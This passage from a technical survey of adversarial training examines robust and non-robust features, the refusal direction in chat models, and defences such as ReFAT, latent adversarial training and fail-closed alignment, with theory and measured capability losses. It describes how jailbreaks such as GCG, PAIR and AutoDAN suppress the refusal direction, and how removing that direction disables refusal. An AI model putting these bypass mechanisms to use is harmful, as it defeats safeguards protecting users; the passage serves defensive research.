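Ordinary training on the robust version produced a partly robust network, although no adversary took part in that run.

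In a second experiment, they altered each picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen target class, then recorded that class as the correct label. Nearly all of these pictures look mislabelled to a person. When the targets were random, a new network trained on the pictures scored 63.3% on ordinary test pictures. When the target was always the next class in the list, so that the robust features pointed to the wrong answer, it still scored 43.7%, where guessing would give 10%. On Restricted ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% and 64.4%. The new networks must have learned from patterns too faint for people to notice.

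These results suggest that adversarial training costs accuracy to the extent that useful features are non-robust. The cost depends on what the non-robust features add to the robust ones, and not on what they can do alone:

$$\text{cost} \approx \text{accuracy(all features)} - \text{accuracy(robust features only)}.$$

A network trained on the non-robust version reached 87.68% accuracy, yet adversarial training on the original pictures lost only 4.4 points, presumably because the robust features contain much of the same information. But in the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, the many weak features together are more accurate than the strong one, so losing them must reduce accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a distribution where a model can be robust without losing accuracy. Ordinary training produces a non-robust classifier there, even though a perfectly accurate and robust one exists.

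### Objections to the feature account

If an alteration fools a network because of a defect in the network, rather than by changing a useful feature, removing the defect needn't reduce accuracy. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that such alterations exist. They fooled the targeted network 99.3% of the time but a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time, whereas standard alterations fooled the new network 82.5% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the mislabelling experiment with the defect-based alterations, test accuracy was 2.8%, compared with 33.2% for standard alterations.

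Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features, in which a network must tell nearly black pictures from nearly white ones. A classifier can be perfectly robust on this task to changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But 10% of the labels were wrong, and a network that had memorised them changed its answer on almost all test pictures after changes of 0.01. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that their original claim was only that some adversarial examples arise from useful features, so fixing defects won't remove them all. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts that both kinds exist and calls Nakkiran's kind "adversarial bugs".

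A second objection is that, in the random-target experiment, altering a picture towards a class can add a faint trace of that class's robust features, which a network could learn from. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features and reached 23.5% accuracy from the random-target pictures, but only 6.8% from the next-class pictures. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which matches the Restricted ImageNet score. The CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%, so the leak may explain more of the result than Goh suggests. The next-class experiment is therefore better evidence for useful non-robust features.

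In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argues that the mislabelling experiment is a special case of learning from another model's errors. He shows that a network can also learn from unaltered pictures with wrong labels. Engstrom and colleagues reply that a model's errors also reflect the features it has learned. For example, if a model labels pictures with green backgrounds as frogs, a second model trained on those labels learns the same association.

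*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) offers the criticism most relevant to predicting general capability. Li and colleagues trained networks on the robust and non-robust versions of the pictures with four learning methods, three of which use no labels. They then measured the accuracy of a linear classifier on the features each network had learned, and divided it by the accuracy reached with the original pictures. The lowest ratio across the four methods on CIFAR-10 was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, the figures were 0.672 and 0.134. The features that adversarial training discards therefore seem to be of little use outside the task in which the network learned them, which is a reason to expect the damage to stay within that task. Li and colleagues also found that networks trained on the robust version had little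 robustness against a stronger set of attacks, so the division into robust and non-robust features is only approximate.

### The refusal direction as a feature

In refusal training, the refusal direction is the natural candidate for a useful feature that an adversary can reverse. The adversary needs a large enough radius to cancel the average difference between harmful and harmless requests, so the refusal direction is robust at small radii but not at large ones.

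Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to compute a candidate direction at every layer and several token positions. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal with little change to other behaviour. This selection helps explain why removing the chosen direction had so little effect on other capabilities. Removing other directions that an adversary could attack may have a larger effect.

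In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) tested whether real jailbreaks act on the refusal direction. They applied four kinds of attack (GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks) to Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. For prompts where the attack succeeded, they compared average activations with and without it. In all three models, the attacks shifted activations opposite to the refusal direction, with far closer alignment than chance would explain.

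They then reset each attacked prompt's position along the direction to the average for harmful requests without an attack, and the attacks succeeded far less often. But the reset could have blocked attacks that worked in some other way, because pushing activations along this direction can make a model refuse even harmless requests. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* avoids this problem by measuring activations without resetting them. Six kinds of attack all reduced activation along the refusal direction, by up to 83%.

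The direction doesn't contain everything a model represents about harm. According to the literature review in *Minionese* (2026), later work found a separate direction for harmfulness and many directions that can control refusal. A model may still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppresses its refusal. Training could teach the model to use this remaining information.

### Training without the refusal direction

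Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), the method of Yu and colleagues, forces the model to do this. It replaces the adversary's search with a fixed alteration. If h is the activation vector of a harmful request at some layer and r is the refusal direction at that layer, the method uses

$$h' = h - r$$

and trains the model to refuse anyway. It makes this change in about half of the training passes on harmful requests, usually in the last half or three quarters of the layers. Harmless requests stay unaltered. Since training changes the activations, the method recomputes r every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. After training, the model runs normally, with nothing removed.

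Yu and colleagues present the subtraction as an approximation of the worst possible alteration. In late layers, it reduced the model's preference for refusing by more than nearly all of 99 random alterations of the same size did. But random alterations are a weak comparison in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a gradient search might find a much worse alteration.

Subtracting r moves the average harmful activation exactly onto the average harmless one. In the earlier Gaussian calculation, no classifier could tell the two classes apart after this shift. Yet when Yu and colleagues removed the direction from a Llama-3-8B model trained with ReFAT, it gave harmful answers to about 10% of harmful requests, compared with 53% before training. Information about harm must remain elsewhere, either in the shapes of the two distributions or at token positions where the averages still differ.

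Suppose harmful requests come in two types, centred at (2, 3) and (2, −3), and harmless requests are centred at (−2, 0). Every coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, and the harmful and harmless classes have equal weight. The refusal direction lies along the first coordinate, because the second coordinates of the two harmful types average to 0, the same as for harmless requests. A classifier that uses both coordinates refuses 0.8% of harmless requests.

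If training removes the refusal direction from all harmful examples, the first coordinate no longer separates the classes, but the second still does. The best rule then refuses when the second coordinate's absolute value exceeds 1.73. It refuses 8.3% of harmless requests and misses 10.2% of the altered harmful ones. If training removes the direction only half the time, the classifier refuses about 5% of harmless requests and misses about 15% of the altered harmful ones.

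The example also suggests a test to run before training. After subtracting r from the activations of harmful requests, we can fit a classifier to separate them from the activations of harmless requests, then measure its errors on new requests. The errors on harmless requests estimate the over-refusal that ReFAT will cause. The classifier has to be non-linear, because logistic regression learns nothing useful from two classes with the same average. A small non-linear network could learn the rule in the example.

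The replacement features have weaknesses too. Some GCG attacks still worked on the trained model by moving the conversation into Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the direction from requests in more languages and styles.

### LAT can strengthen the refusal direction

LAT's adversary can alter activations in any direction, but only within a fixed radius, and this can have the opposite effect on the model. In the earlier Gaussian calculation, the best robust classifier turns towards the refusal direction as the radius grows. Ilyas and colleagues also find in their Gaussian analysis that robust training can bring a classifier's direction closer to the line between the class averages.

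Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found something similar in a language model. They compared the ordinary Llama-2-7B-chat with two other versions, one trained with LAT at layer 4 and the other with embedding-space adversarial training. For each model, they computed the activation differences between 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, then calculated how much of the variation in these differences lay along a few directions.

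| Model | First component | Second component | Refusals after removing the model's own refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| Embedding-space adversarial training | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| LAT | about 54% | about 20% | 16.9% |

LAT concentrated the difference between harmful and harmless requests in two directions, although Abbas and colleagues had expected it to spread out. In all three models, the LAT model's refusal direction was also the most damaging one to remove. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the LAT model is more vulnerable than the original to removal of its own refusal direction, but the confidence intervals (13.7–20.1% and 16.9–23.9%) overlap. Embedding-space training has a much clearer advantage.

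Training against limited alterations rewards a model for enlarging its main signal, but a larger signal doesn't help if someone removes it completely. That would explain the concentration, but not why harmful and harmless activations appeared less separated in plots of the LAT model. The study covered only one model and one attacked layer, so its results don't establish how LAT changes refusal in general. They do make it unsafe to assume that LAT and ReFAT discard the same features, because ReFAT trains the model to work without the refusal direction, whereas LAT at a moderate radius may make the model depend on it more.

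### Several refusal mechanisms in one model

A model trained with ReFAT could come to rely on another single direction for refusal. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* tries to prevent this by training in ten rounds. Each round uses gradients to find a direction whose removal disables refusal, then fine-tunes the model to refuse harmful requests with that direction and all earlier ones removed at every layer. A penalty keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

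After ten rounds on Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%. In a variant that removed only the newest direction in each round, the rate rose to 97%. Three of the directions could also cause refusal by themselves, as adding any one of them reduced compliance with harmless requests to below 10%.

Among the jailbreaks, GCG weakened each of the first five directions by 10–15%, while AutoDAN and PAIR weakened the first two by 53–58% and the next three by 25–45%. The last five directions were barely active on any prompt, harmful or harmless. The paper suggests that the later rounds taught the model to refuse through non-linear mechanisms that don't appear as directions. The evidence therefore supports about five separate directions plus something unidentified, rather than ten equal safeguards.

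### Whether the loss spreads beyond refusal

A feature that becomes useless for refusal may still be available for other tasks. In ReFAT, fail-closed training and one-sided LAT, the trainer alters activations only for harmful requests, so general capability can fall only if training changes weights that other tasks need. Such changes are more likely if those tasks use the same directions as refusal.

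Chance overlap between directions is too small to matter much. Suppose a task depends on activations along one direction, and activations vary equally in all directions. If the cosine of the angle between this direction and a removed one is c, the removal takes away a share c² of the variation the task depends on. In 4,096 dimensions, c² averages 1/4,096 for random directions, so removing ten of them takes away about 0.24%. A substantial loss requires refusal and other tasks to share directions by more than chance.

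Yu and colleagues tested this in models that had not been adversarially trained by holding the position along the refusal direction constant while the models took general tests. MMLU scores fell by 0.4 points for Llama-3-8B, 0.8 for Mistral-7B and 0.2 for Gemma-7B. MT-Bench scores fell slightly for the first two and rose for the third. In the paper's text, the constant is the average for harmful requests, but the table lists the intervention that uses the average for harmless ones. Either way, the models did almost as well on these tests when they could not use differences along this direction.

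The choice of constant matters. In early trials, setting the position to zero significantly degraded performance. Llama-3-8B's activations on harmless requests are not centred near zero along this direction, so the change probably produced activations unlike any the model normally computes. A drop in scores after such a change doesn't prove that other tasks need the direction.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* provides some evidence of sharing. When training used differences between average activations instead of directions found by gradients, Gemma2-2B's accuracy on six general tests fell by 5.1%. The paper suggests that the averages also capture harmless concepts. For example, a difference between crime questions and cooking questions includes topic and style as well as harm. Since training removed these directions only on harmful requests, changes to the weights must have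 caused the drop on the general tests.

In another experiment on the same model, training caused over-refusal without a comparable loss of knowledge. With no penalty for changing harmless answers, the trained model complied with only 40.8% of harmless requests, compared with 94.5% at the largest penalty tested. Accuracy on the general tests was 61.2% before training, 60.0% after training without the penalty, and 60.5% after training with the largest penalty. A forecast that inferred lost knowledge from over-refusal would have greatly overestimated the loss. But these tests are a poor measure of answer quality, which refusals would affect directly.

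Adversarial training could also reduce general capability by leaving the network less room to store features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlap does little harm on typical inputs, where few features are active, but an adversary can activate many overlapping features at once. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small models to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features the models represented per dimension. Interference between features was about twice as large in an ordinary model as in a robust one.

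Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition directly in real image networks, so they used sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct activations from a small number of features. The activations of more robust networks were easier to reconstruct, which is indirect evidence that robustness reduces superposition. If LAT had the same effect throughout a language model, the model could lose knowledge even on topics unrelated to refusal. But the image networks were trained against attacks on every class from the start, whereas LAT is a short fine-tuning run that usually attacks only harmful requests, so it probably needs much less of the model's capacity.

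A trainer can check for shared directions before LAT by running the adversary on the model and finding the main directions in which it changes the activations. The trainer can then fix the activations along those directions at their average for ordinary prompts and repeat the general tests. The drop in scores is a rough measure of how much other tasks depend on those directions. This test can't detect damage from later weight changes, so it doesn't replace a pilot run, even if the drop is small.

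### Cases where adversarial training improved performance

Discarding non-robust features can also help. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that robust image networks were less accurate than ordinary ones on ImageNet, but often more accurate after further training on other image tasks. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that robust features remain useful under other learning methods. Engstrom and colleagues discuss experiments in which robust networks were better at transferring the artistic style of one picture to another, without being trained for it.

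Embedding-space adversarial training has raised clean scores in language models. FreeLB (Zhu, Cheng et al., 2019) raised BERT-base's average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, from 78.3 to 79.4, but raised the stronger RoBERTa-large's score only from 88.5 to 88.8. SMART (Jiang, He et al., 2020), which penalises changes in a model's predictions when its embeddings change slightly, also improved scores on such tests. Liu, Cheng et al. (2020) extended the idea to pretraining with ALUM and also reported better clean performance.

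These gains may not extend to refusal training. FreeLB and SMART altered examples of every class and measured the gain on the task they were training. This made the model less likely to overfit a limited training set, which is also how adversarial training can help image classifiers when data are scarce. One-sided LAT applies the adversary only to harmful requests, where the desired answer is nearly always a refusal, so there is no similar reason to expect the model to improve at algebra or history.

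The image networks also had more opportunity to learn new features than a chat model has during LAT. They trained adversarially on all of ImageNet, and Salman and colleagues then trained them further on each new task. A chat model already has its general features before LAT begins, and users expect its other abilities to work afterwards without further training.

A gain is most plausible in over-refusal, because it is part of the task that LAT trains. If the original model refuses harmless requests because of superficial wording, an adversary that makes the wording unreliable could lead the model to rely on a better feature. Sheshadri and colleagues measured a small rise in compliance after adding adversaries to refusal training, which would fit this explanation but may be noise. For knowledge and answer quality, the target-free method of Chen and colleagues is the closest counterpart to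 SMART, because it also trains on altered harmless requests.

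## Check the prediction against theory for transformers

The formulas so far describe classifiers that give each feature a fixed weight, but a chat model is a transformer, and its attention layers compute new weights for every prompt. Several recent papers prove results about adversarial training of transformers by studying in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt without changing the model's parameters. One of them provides a useful check on the earlier calculations by testing the Gaussian formula on transformers in a setting where the formula's assumptions hold.

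### How a transformer learns from its prompt

The prompt contains N examples, each with features $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, followed by a query x with no label. In a regression task the label is $y=\beta^{\top}x$, where the vector β changes from prompt to prompt. The model trains on many such prompts, so it can't memorise β and has to infer it from the examples.

Ordinary attention compares the query with each example and uses a function called softmax to turn the similarities into shares that add up to one. Linear attention leaves out the softmax. The prediction of a single linear layer can then be written as

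$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, x_i^{\top} A\, x.$$

The model adds up the labels, weighting each one by the similarity between its example and the query. The matrix A defines similarity and is learned in training. If the features are independent with variance 1, the average of $y_i x_i$ approaches β as the prompt gets longer, so setting A to the identity matrix gives the right answer. The model is simple enough that its training can be analyzed exactly.

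### Embedding-space training in a simplified transformer

Shaopeng Fu and Di Wang, in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, add to this model an embedding matrix W that multiplies every feature vector before the attention layer. The adversary can change each example's embedding by up to ε in L2 norm but can't change the labels or the query. Training minimises the squared error of the prediction under the worst such change.

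This min-max problem has no convenient solution, so Fu and Wang minimise a surrogate, a simpler loss that is never smaller than the original. Let Λ be the covariance matrix of the features and tr(Λ) the sum of their variances. For a long prompt, the trained model's prediction is

$$\hat{y}=\beta^{\top}\Lambda W^{\top}\big(W\Lambda^{2}W^{\top}+\varepsilon^{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)\,I\big)^{-1}W\Lambda\,x.$$

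The term with ε² has the same effect as τI in the robust Gaussian classifier: the model relies less on features with little variance.

The case of one feature with variance 1 shows where the clean loss comes from. The embedding multiplies the feature by a number w, and the model predicts mβx for some multiplier m. Apart from a constant factor, the surrogate loss is

$$(1-m)^2+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{w^2}\,m^2.$$

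The first term is the clean error. The second is the damage done by the adversary, which grows with m because a larger multiplier passes on more of any change to the examples. The minimum is at

$$m=\frac{w^2}{w^2+\varepsilon^2}.$$

Adversarial training therefore shrinks every prediction towards zero. The table gives the resulting clean error and a factor that appears in the robustness bound below.

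| Embedding scale w | Radius ε | Multiplier m | Clean squared error, share of label variance | w⁴/(w⁴+ε⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 64% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 4% | 0.94 |

Only the ratio ε/w matters, so a model that doubles the scale of its embeddings during training reduces the loss at ε = 1 from 25% to 4%. Rescaling can weaken a fixed-radius perturbation in LAT in the same way.

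These percentages should not be used as forecasts, even for this small model, because they depend on the surrogate. With one feature and a long prompt, the original problem is easy to solve. The adversary's best strategy is to shift every example so that the estimate of β moves in the same direction. The worst error, as a multiple of the size of the correct answer, is then

$$|1-m| + 0.80\,\frac{\varepsilon}{w}\,m,$$

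where 0.80 is the average absolute value of a standard Gaussian. Between m = 0 and m = 1 this is a straight line, so the best multiplier is at one end. If ε is below about 1.25w, the best choice is m = 1, with no clean loss at all. Above that radius it is m = 0, and the model always predicts zero. At ε = w = 1, the surrogate's multiplier of 0.5 gives a worst-case squared error of 81% of the label variance, compared with 64% for a multiplier of 1. The surrogate's solution is worse on both clean and attacked prompts.

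The surrogate formula gives absurd results at a chat model's dimensions. With d independent features of variance 1, the multiplier becomes w²/(w²+dε²), and an embedding has a length of about w√d. For d = 4,096 and a radius of 5% of that length, the multiplier is about 1/42,000, so the model would ignore its prompt. Yet Xhonneux and colleagues trained usable chat models at radii of 5–10% of the average embedding length.

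### A robustness bound that falls as the radius grows

The main theorem of Fu and Wang concerns a different attack, which takes place after training. The attacker changes the features of the last M examples in the prompt by up to ρ each, before the embedding. The attack comes from earlier work by Fu, Ding and colleagues, in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, and stands for a jailbreak that appends text to a request. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of W, which measure how much the embedding stretches different directions, then

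$$\text{robust error}\;\le\; O\!\left(\Big(1+\frac{M\rho^2}{N^2}\Big)\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1).$$

The symbol O hides constant factors. For a fixed embedding, the first term falls as ε grows, and Fu and Wang use this to explain why training on altered embeddings protects against altered text. They also use the singular values to design an extra training penalty.

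The error can rise while its upper bound falls. In the one-feature example, if the attacker can change only a fixed number of examples while the prompt gets longer, the altered examples have almost no influence on the average, so the robust error approaches the clean error. With w = 1, the clean error rises from 0 to 64% of the label variance as ε goes from 0 to 2, while the factor in the bound falls from 1 to 0.06. This is consistent with the theorem because the O(1) constant at the end of the bound is large enough to cover the rising error.

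Shrinkage does help against a stronger attacker. If the attacker can change every example, a smaller multiplier reduces the worst error once ρ exceeds about 1.25 standard deviations of the feature. If only half the examples are open to attack, the threshold doubles.

The theorem also gives no limit on the clean loss, which a capability forecast needs. When Fu and Wang applied ordinary embedding-space training to six chat models at the same radius, answer quality fell in all six, but by very different amounts, which the bound does not predict.

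### A direct test of the Gaussian formula

Kumano studies classification, which is closer to the earlier calculations. Each task has two Gaussian classes and its own random rotation of the coordinates. The adversary changes only the query, within an L2 radius. The best possible classifier for each task is the robust Gaussian classifier, so the transformer has to infer the direction $(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$ from the unaltered examples in the prompt.

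A deep enough linear transformer learns to do this. After adversarial training on T tasks with N examples each, its robust error on a new task exceeds the best possible by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T + 1/N. Ordinary training doesn't reach the best robust error even with unlimited data, unless μ lies entirely in directions with the same variance. That is also the only case without a permanent clean loss.

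The proof requires at least as many layers as there are different variances among the directions that contribute to μ. Each layer can multiply by Σ once more, so L layers can combine the vectors μ, Σμ and so on up to $\Sigma^{L-1}\mu$. This depth is sufficient but may not be necessary. In an experiment with ten different variances, two layers came close to the best robust error.

That experiment used 100 features, ten of them informative, and a radius of 0.8. For i from 1 to 10, feature i had a mean of i/10 and a variance of (i/10)·10^(−1+2(i−1)/9). Putting these values into the formula from the section on unlimited data gives τ ≈ 1.02 and the last row of the table below. The other rows show the scores of ten-layer linear transformers that Kumano trained on 1,000 tasks.

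| Examples in the prompt | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Clean loss, points | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6% | 84.8% | −0.2 | 67.8% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 92.4% | 2.7 | 75.5% |
| 100 | 98.0% | 93.6% | 4.4 | 76.6% |
| 500 | 98.7% | 94.1% | 4.6 | 77.5% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% | 94.0% | 4.4 | 77.6% |
| Gaussian formula, unlimited data | 99.3% | 94.3% | 5.0 | 77.8% |

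With 500 or more examples, the adversarially trained transformers' clean and robust accuracy are both within 0.3 points of the formula's predictions. The loss in clean accuracy is close to zero with ten examples and grows towards a permanent value as examples are added, so a pilot run with little data would not have shown it. Anyone who has written code for the Gaussian calculation can test that code on these means and variances.

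The formula does much worse on the robust accuracy of the ordinary model. It predicts about 5%, but the trained models averaged 45% with 1,000 examples and varied widely between runs. As in the earlier two-feature example, the ordinary direction is much more sensitive to small errors than the robust one.

### How many examples robust prediction needs

Kumano also proves that one example in the prompt can be enough for ordinary prediction when robust prediction needs a number proportional to √d, if each is allowed the same excess over its own lowest possible error. The result holds when the mean's length is proportional to √d, every variance stays within fixed limits, and the adversary's radius is only a constant amount less than the mean's length. The adversary can then cancel almost all of the difference between the classes.

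For example, with 4,096 features of variance 1, a mean of length 64 and a radius of 63, the lowest possible robust error is 15.9%. A model that averages the training examples, each multiplied by its label, has almost no clean error after one example, but an attack succeeds on nearly every query. Its robust error falls to about 31% with 64 examples and 18% with 320. With a radius of 32, one example is enough for almost perfect robust accuracy.

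The factor √d is therefore no more useful for predicting capability loss here than it was for image classifiers.

### Results on real images

Kumano trained six-layer models with softmax attention to see whether the trade-off appears in a more realistic transformer. The models had to distinguish two classes of picture using 50 examples of each. The test classes did not appear in training. The adversary altered a compressed, 512-number description of the query picture but not the examples.

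| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | Ordinary | 77.4% | 27.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 67.0% | 52.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Ordinary | 78.0% | 23.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Adversarial | 74.6% | 62.4% |

Clean accuracy fell by 10.4 points on Tiny ImageNet and 3.4 points on Caltech-256, although the architecture and radius were the same. The second figure is uncertain because scores varied by almost four points between runs. Still, Caltech-256 had the larger gain in robustness, so the amount of clean accuracy lost for a given gain in robustness depends heavily on the data. Each adversarial run started from the ordinarily trained model, as LAT does, but then trained on every kind of task the model would face.

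### When the architecture causes the loss

Clean performance can also fall because the model is too simple to represent a good robust rule. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025), in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, analyse a single linear layer. Each training task has one strong feature, which always equals the label, and d−1 weak features, which have the right sign but a size between 0 and λ. The strong feature's position differs between tasks. A simple rule, taking the sign of the feature with the largest absolute value, solves every task and tolerates changes of up to 0.5 in every feature.

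The single layer can't represent that rule. Above a radius of

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}+\frac{3}{2}\cdot\frac{2-\lambda}{(d-1)\lambda^2+3},$$

the best it can do is output zero for every query. With λ = 0.1, this radius is about 0.94 for 20 features but only 0.11 for 4,096. At a radius of 0.2 and 4,096 features, adversarial training would destroy the model's accuracy even though a perfect robust rule exists. The undersized image networks of Mądry and colleagues, which gave every picture the same label, failed in a similar way.

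At smaller radii, the layer gives more weight to strong features and can lose accuracy when they are unreliable. Suppose the strong feature is 20 times as large as each weak one and has the wrong sign in 5% of cases, while the weak features are always right. Kumano and colleagues show that with more than 20 weak features, the ordinary model's average prediction is correct even in those cases. The adversarially trained model still follows the strong feature when 360 weak features point the other way, so with 100 weak features it gets 5% of clean queries wrong. This is the same trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues describe, but here the model has to find the strong feature from the prompt.

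The same paper takes layers trained only on artificial tasks and tests them on pairs of classes from real image datasets. On handwritten digits, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 94% to 93% and raised robust accuracy from 4% to 72%. On CIFAR-10, it lowered clean accuracy from 68% to 64% and raised robust accuracy from 21% to 34%.

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes another way softmax attention can fail, using a small image transformer on a task that doesn't involve in-context learning. One patch of each image carries a signal of length ‖μ‖, the other patches contain noise, and the adversary may alter all of them. When the perturbation radius is small, training proceeds much as it would without an adversary. When the radius exceeds roughly ‖μ‖ divided by the logarithm of the attention layer's hidden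 dimension, the adversary cancels the differences that attention would learn from. The model then gives all patches nearly equal attention and becomes a linear classifier.

The upper bound on clean error has the same form in both cases, but the guarantee at the larger radius requires more training examples or a clearer signal. The guarantee no longer applies at radii larger than the signal's length.

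Equal attention to every token would damage far more than refusal in a chat model. But the theorem assumes training starts from random weights, while a chat model's attention already works when LAT begins. A trainer can compare attention patterns on ordinary prompts before and after a pilot run to see whether they have become more uniform.

### Training against altered examples

In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) found much smaller losses for some attacks. They trained eight-layer GPT-2-style transformers on regression tasks with 20 features and 40 examples. The adversary tried to force a particular wrong prediction by replacing the features, labels or both in a few examples. Its changes could be any size, but it could alter only one or three examples in each training prompt.

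The clean loss was very small after training against altered features, with or without altered labels, and moderate after training against altered labels alone. Training with three altered examples gave considerable protection against seven.

None of these losses had to be permanent. The tasks contain no noise, so any 20 unaltered examples determine β exactly. If three of the 40 are altered, the true β fits the other 37. Any candidate that fits 37 examples must fit at least 34 unaltered ones, so it must equal the true β. The same argument works for up to ten altered examples. A perfect learner could therefore ignore the altered examples and lose nothing on clean prompts, so the moderate loss with altered labels must come from the transformer's imperfect learning.

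Anwar and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning made models almost as robust as adversarial training from the start. They compared 500,000 steps of ordinary training followed by 100,000 adversarial steps with 500,000 adversarial steps from scratch. This is encouraging for LAT, which is also a short addition to a trained model.

They also prove that an attacker can force a single linear layer to make any prediction by replacing one example. When they used the same attacks on GPT-2-type models, the predictions got worse but did not move to the attacker's target. Theorems about linear attention may therefore be wrong about which weaknesses a standard transformer has.

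### What is missing for refusal

The transformer results extend the image theory by showing how depth and attention limit what adversarial training can learn, and by testing the Gaussian formula on a model that has to infer each task from its prompt. But in all of them the adversary attacks the same kind of task used to measure clean accuracy, and none has a separate class of harmless requests that the adversary leaves alone. Fu and Wang's objective for real chat models includes a loss on ordinary instructions, but their theoretical model leaves it out.

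Adding such a loss to the one-feature surrogate shows how much it could matter. Let u be the weight of the error on unaltered prompts, relative to the clean term that the surrogate already contains. The best multiplier becomes

$$m=\frac{1+u}{1+u+\varepsilon^2/w^2}.$$

At ε = w, a weight of 7 reduces the clean error from 25% to 1.2% of the label variance. This calculation still applies the same multiplier to harmful and harmless prompts. A chat model that can tell them apart could treat them differently and might lose nothing on the harmless ones. A model that confuses them could start refusing both.

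The attacks also differ in where they act. In Kumano's analysis the adversary alters only the query, and in Fu and Wang's it alters only the examples. In LAT the adversary can alter every position of the prompt at several layers, including the positions that contain the request. The model's knowledge of what counts as harmful is also in its weights, which LAT changes, rather than learned from labelled examples in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues describe guarantees for general transformer architectures as an open problem. A theorem about refusal would also need to cover one-sided attacks, attacks on several layers, and a model that already has other abilities to lose.

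## Compare the prediction with measured losses

No theorem fully covers refusal training, so a forecast needs checking against trained chat models. Published measurements range from no loss to a near-collapse of answer quality, sometimes for the same method. They vary partly because researchers used different tests and compared the trained models with different baselines.

### How to measure the loss

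To measure the capability lost to the adversary, a trainer needs a control run for each adversarial run. The control uses the same harmful requests, refusals, benign data, loss weights and number of steps, but sets the radius to zero. Comparing the trained model with the original chat model mixes the effect of the adversary with the effect of fine-tuning. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) isolates one component of a different training method by comparing runs with and without it on the same data and configuration. It averages five runs with different random seeds.

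Scores can vary a lot between runs that differ only in their random seed. When Sheshadri and colleagues ran refusal training on Llama-2-7B three times, the average MT-Bench score had a standard error of 0.45 points out of ten, so a drop of half a point would have been undetectable. A small test also adds noise. With 100 prompts and compliance near 90%, the standard error from the choice of prompts is three percentage points.

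The runs should cover several radii, because one radius cannot show where the capability loss begins or how fast it grows. Each run also needs an attack success rate, since a setting that causes no capability loss may not protect against attacks. The three capability losses need separate tests, with chat formatting on.

| Test | Task | Score | Cost measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Choose one of four answers to exam questions in 57 subjects | Share correct (guessing gives 25%) | Knowledge |
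| MT-Bench | Answer open-ended questions, usually with a follow-up | Mark out of 10 from a judge model | Answer quality |
| AlpacaEval win rate | Follow varied instructions | Share of answers that a judge model prefers to those of a fixed reference model | Answer quality |
| XSTest | Answer harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to "kill" a computer process | Share answered | Over-refusal |
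| OR-Bench | Answer similar requests from a larger collection | Share refused | Over-refusal |

### Comparisons with a matched control

The best evidence on LAT comes from Sheshadri and colleagues, who ran refusal training with and without adversaries. The table gives averages and standard errors over three runs. Compliance is the share of harmless requests that the model answered, and the last two columns give attack success rates.

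| Model and training | MMLU | MT-Bench | Compliance | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 63.8% | 8.39 | 100% | 8.9% | 19.7% |
| Refusal training | 63.9 ± 0.0% | 8.36 ± 0.09 | 100% | 14.3% | 3.9% |
| With embedding and hidden-layer adversaries | 61.3 ± 0.9% | 8.29 ± 0.13 | 99.8% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Llama-2-7B, original | 46.4% | 6.33 | 97.6% | 17.7% | 16.8% |
| Refusal training | 45.6 ± 1.2% | 6.32 ± 0.45 | 93.6 ± 3.5% | 12.2% | 21.0% |
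| With embedding adversary only | 44.8 ± 0.3% | 6.22 ± 0.02 | 94.4 ± 2.8% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
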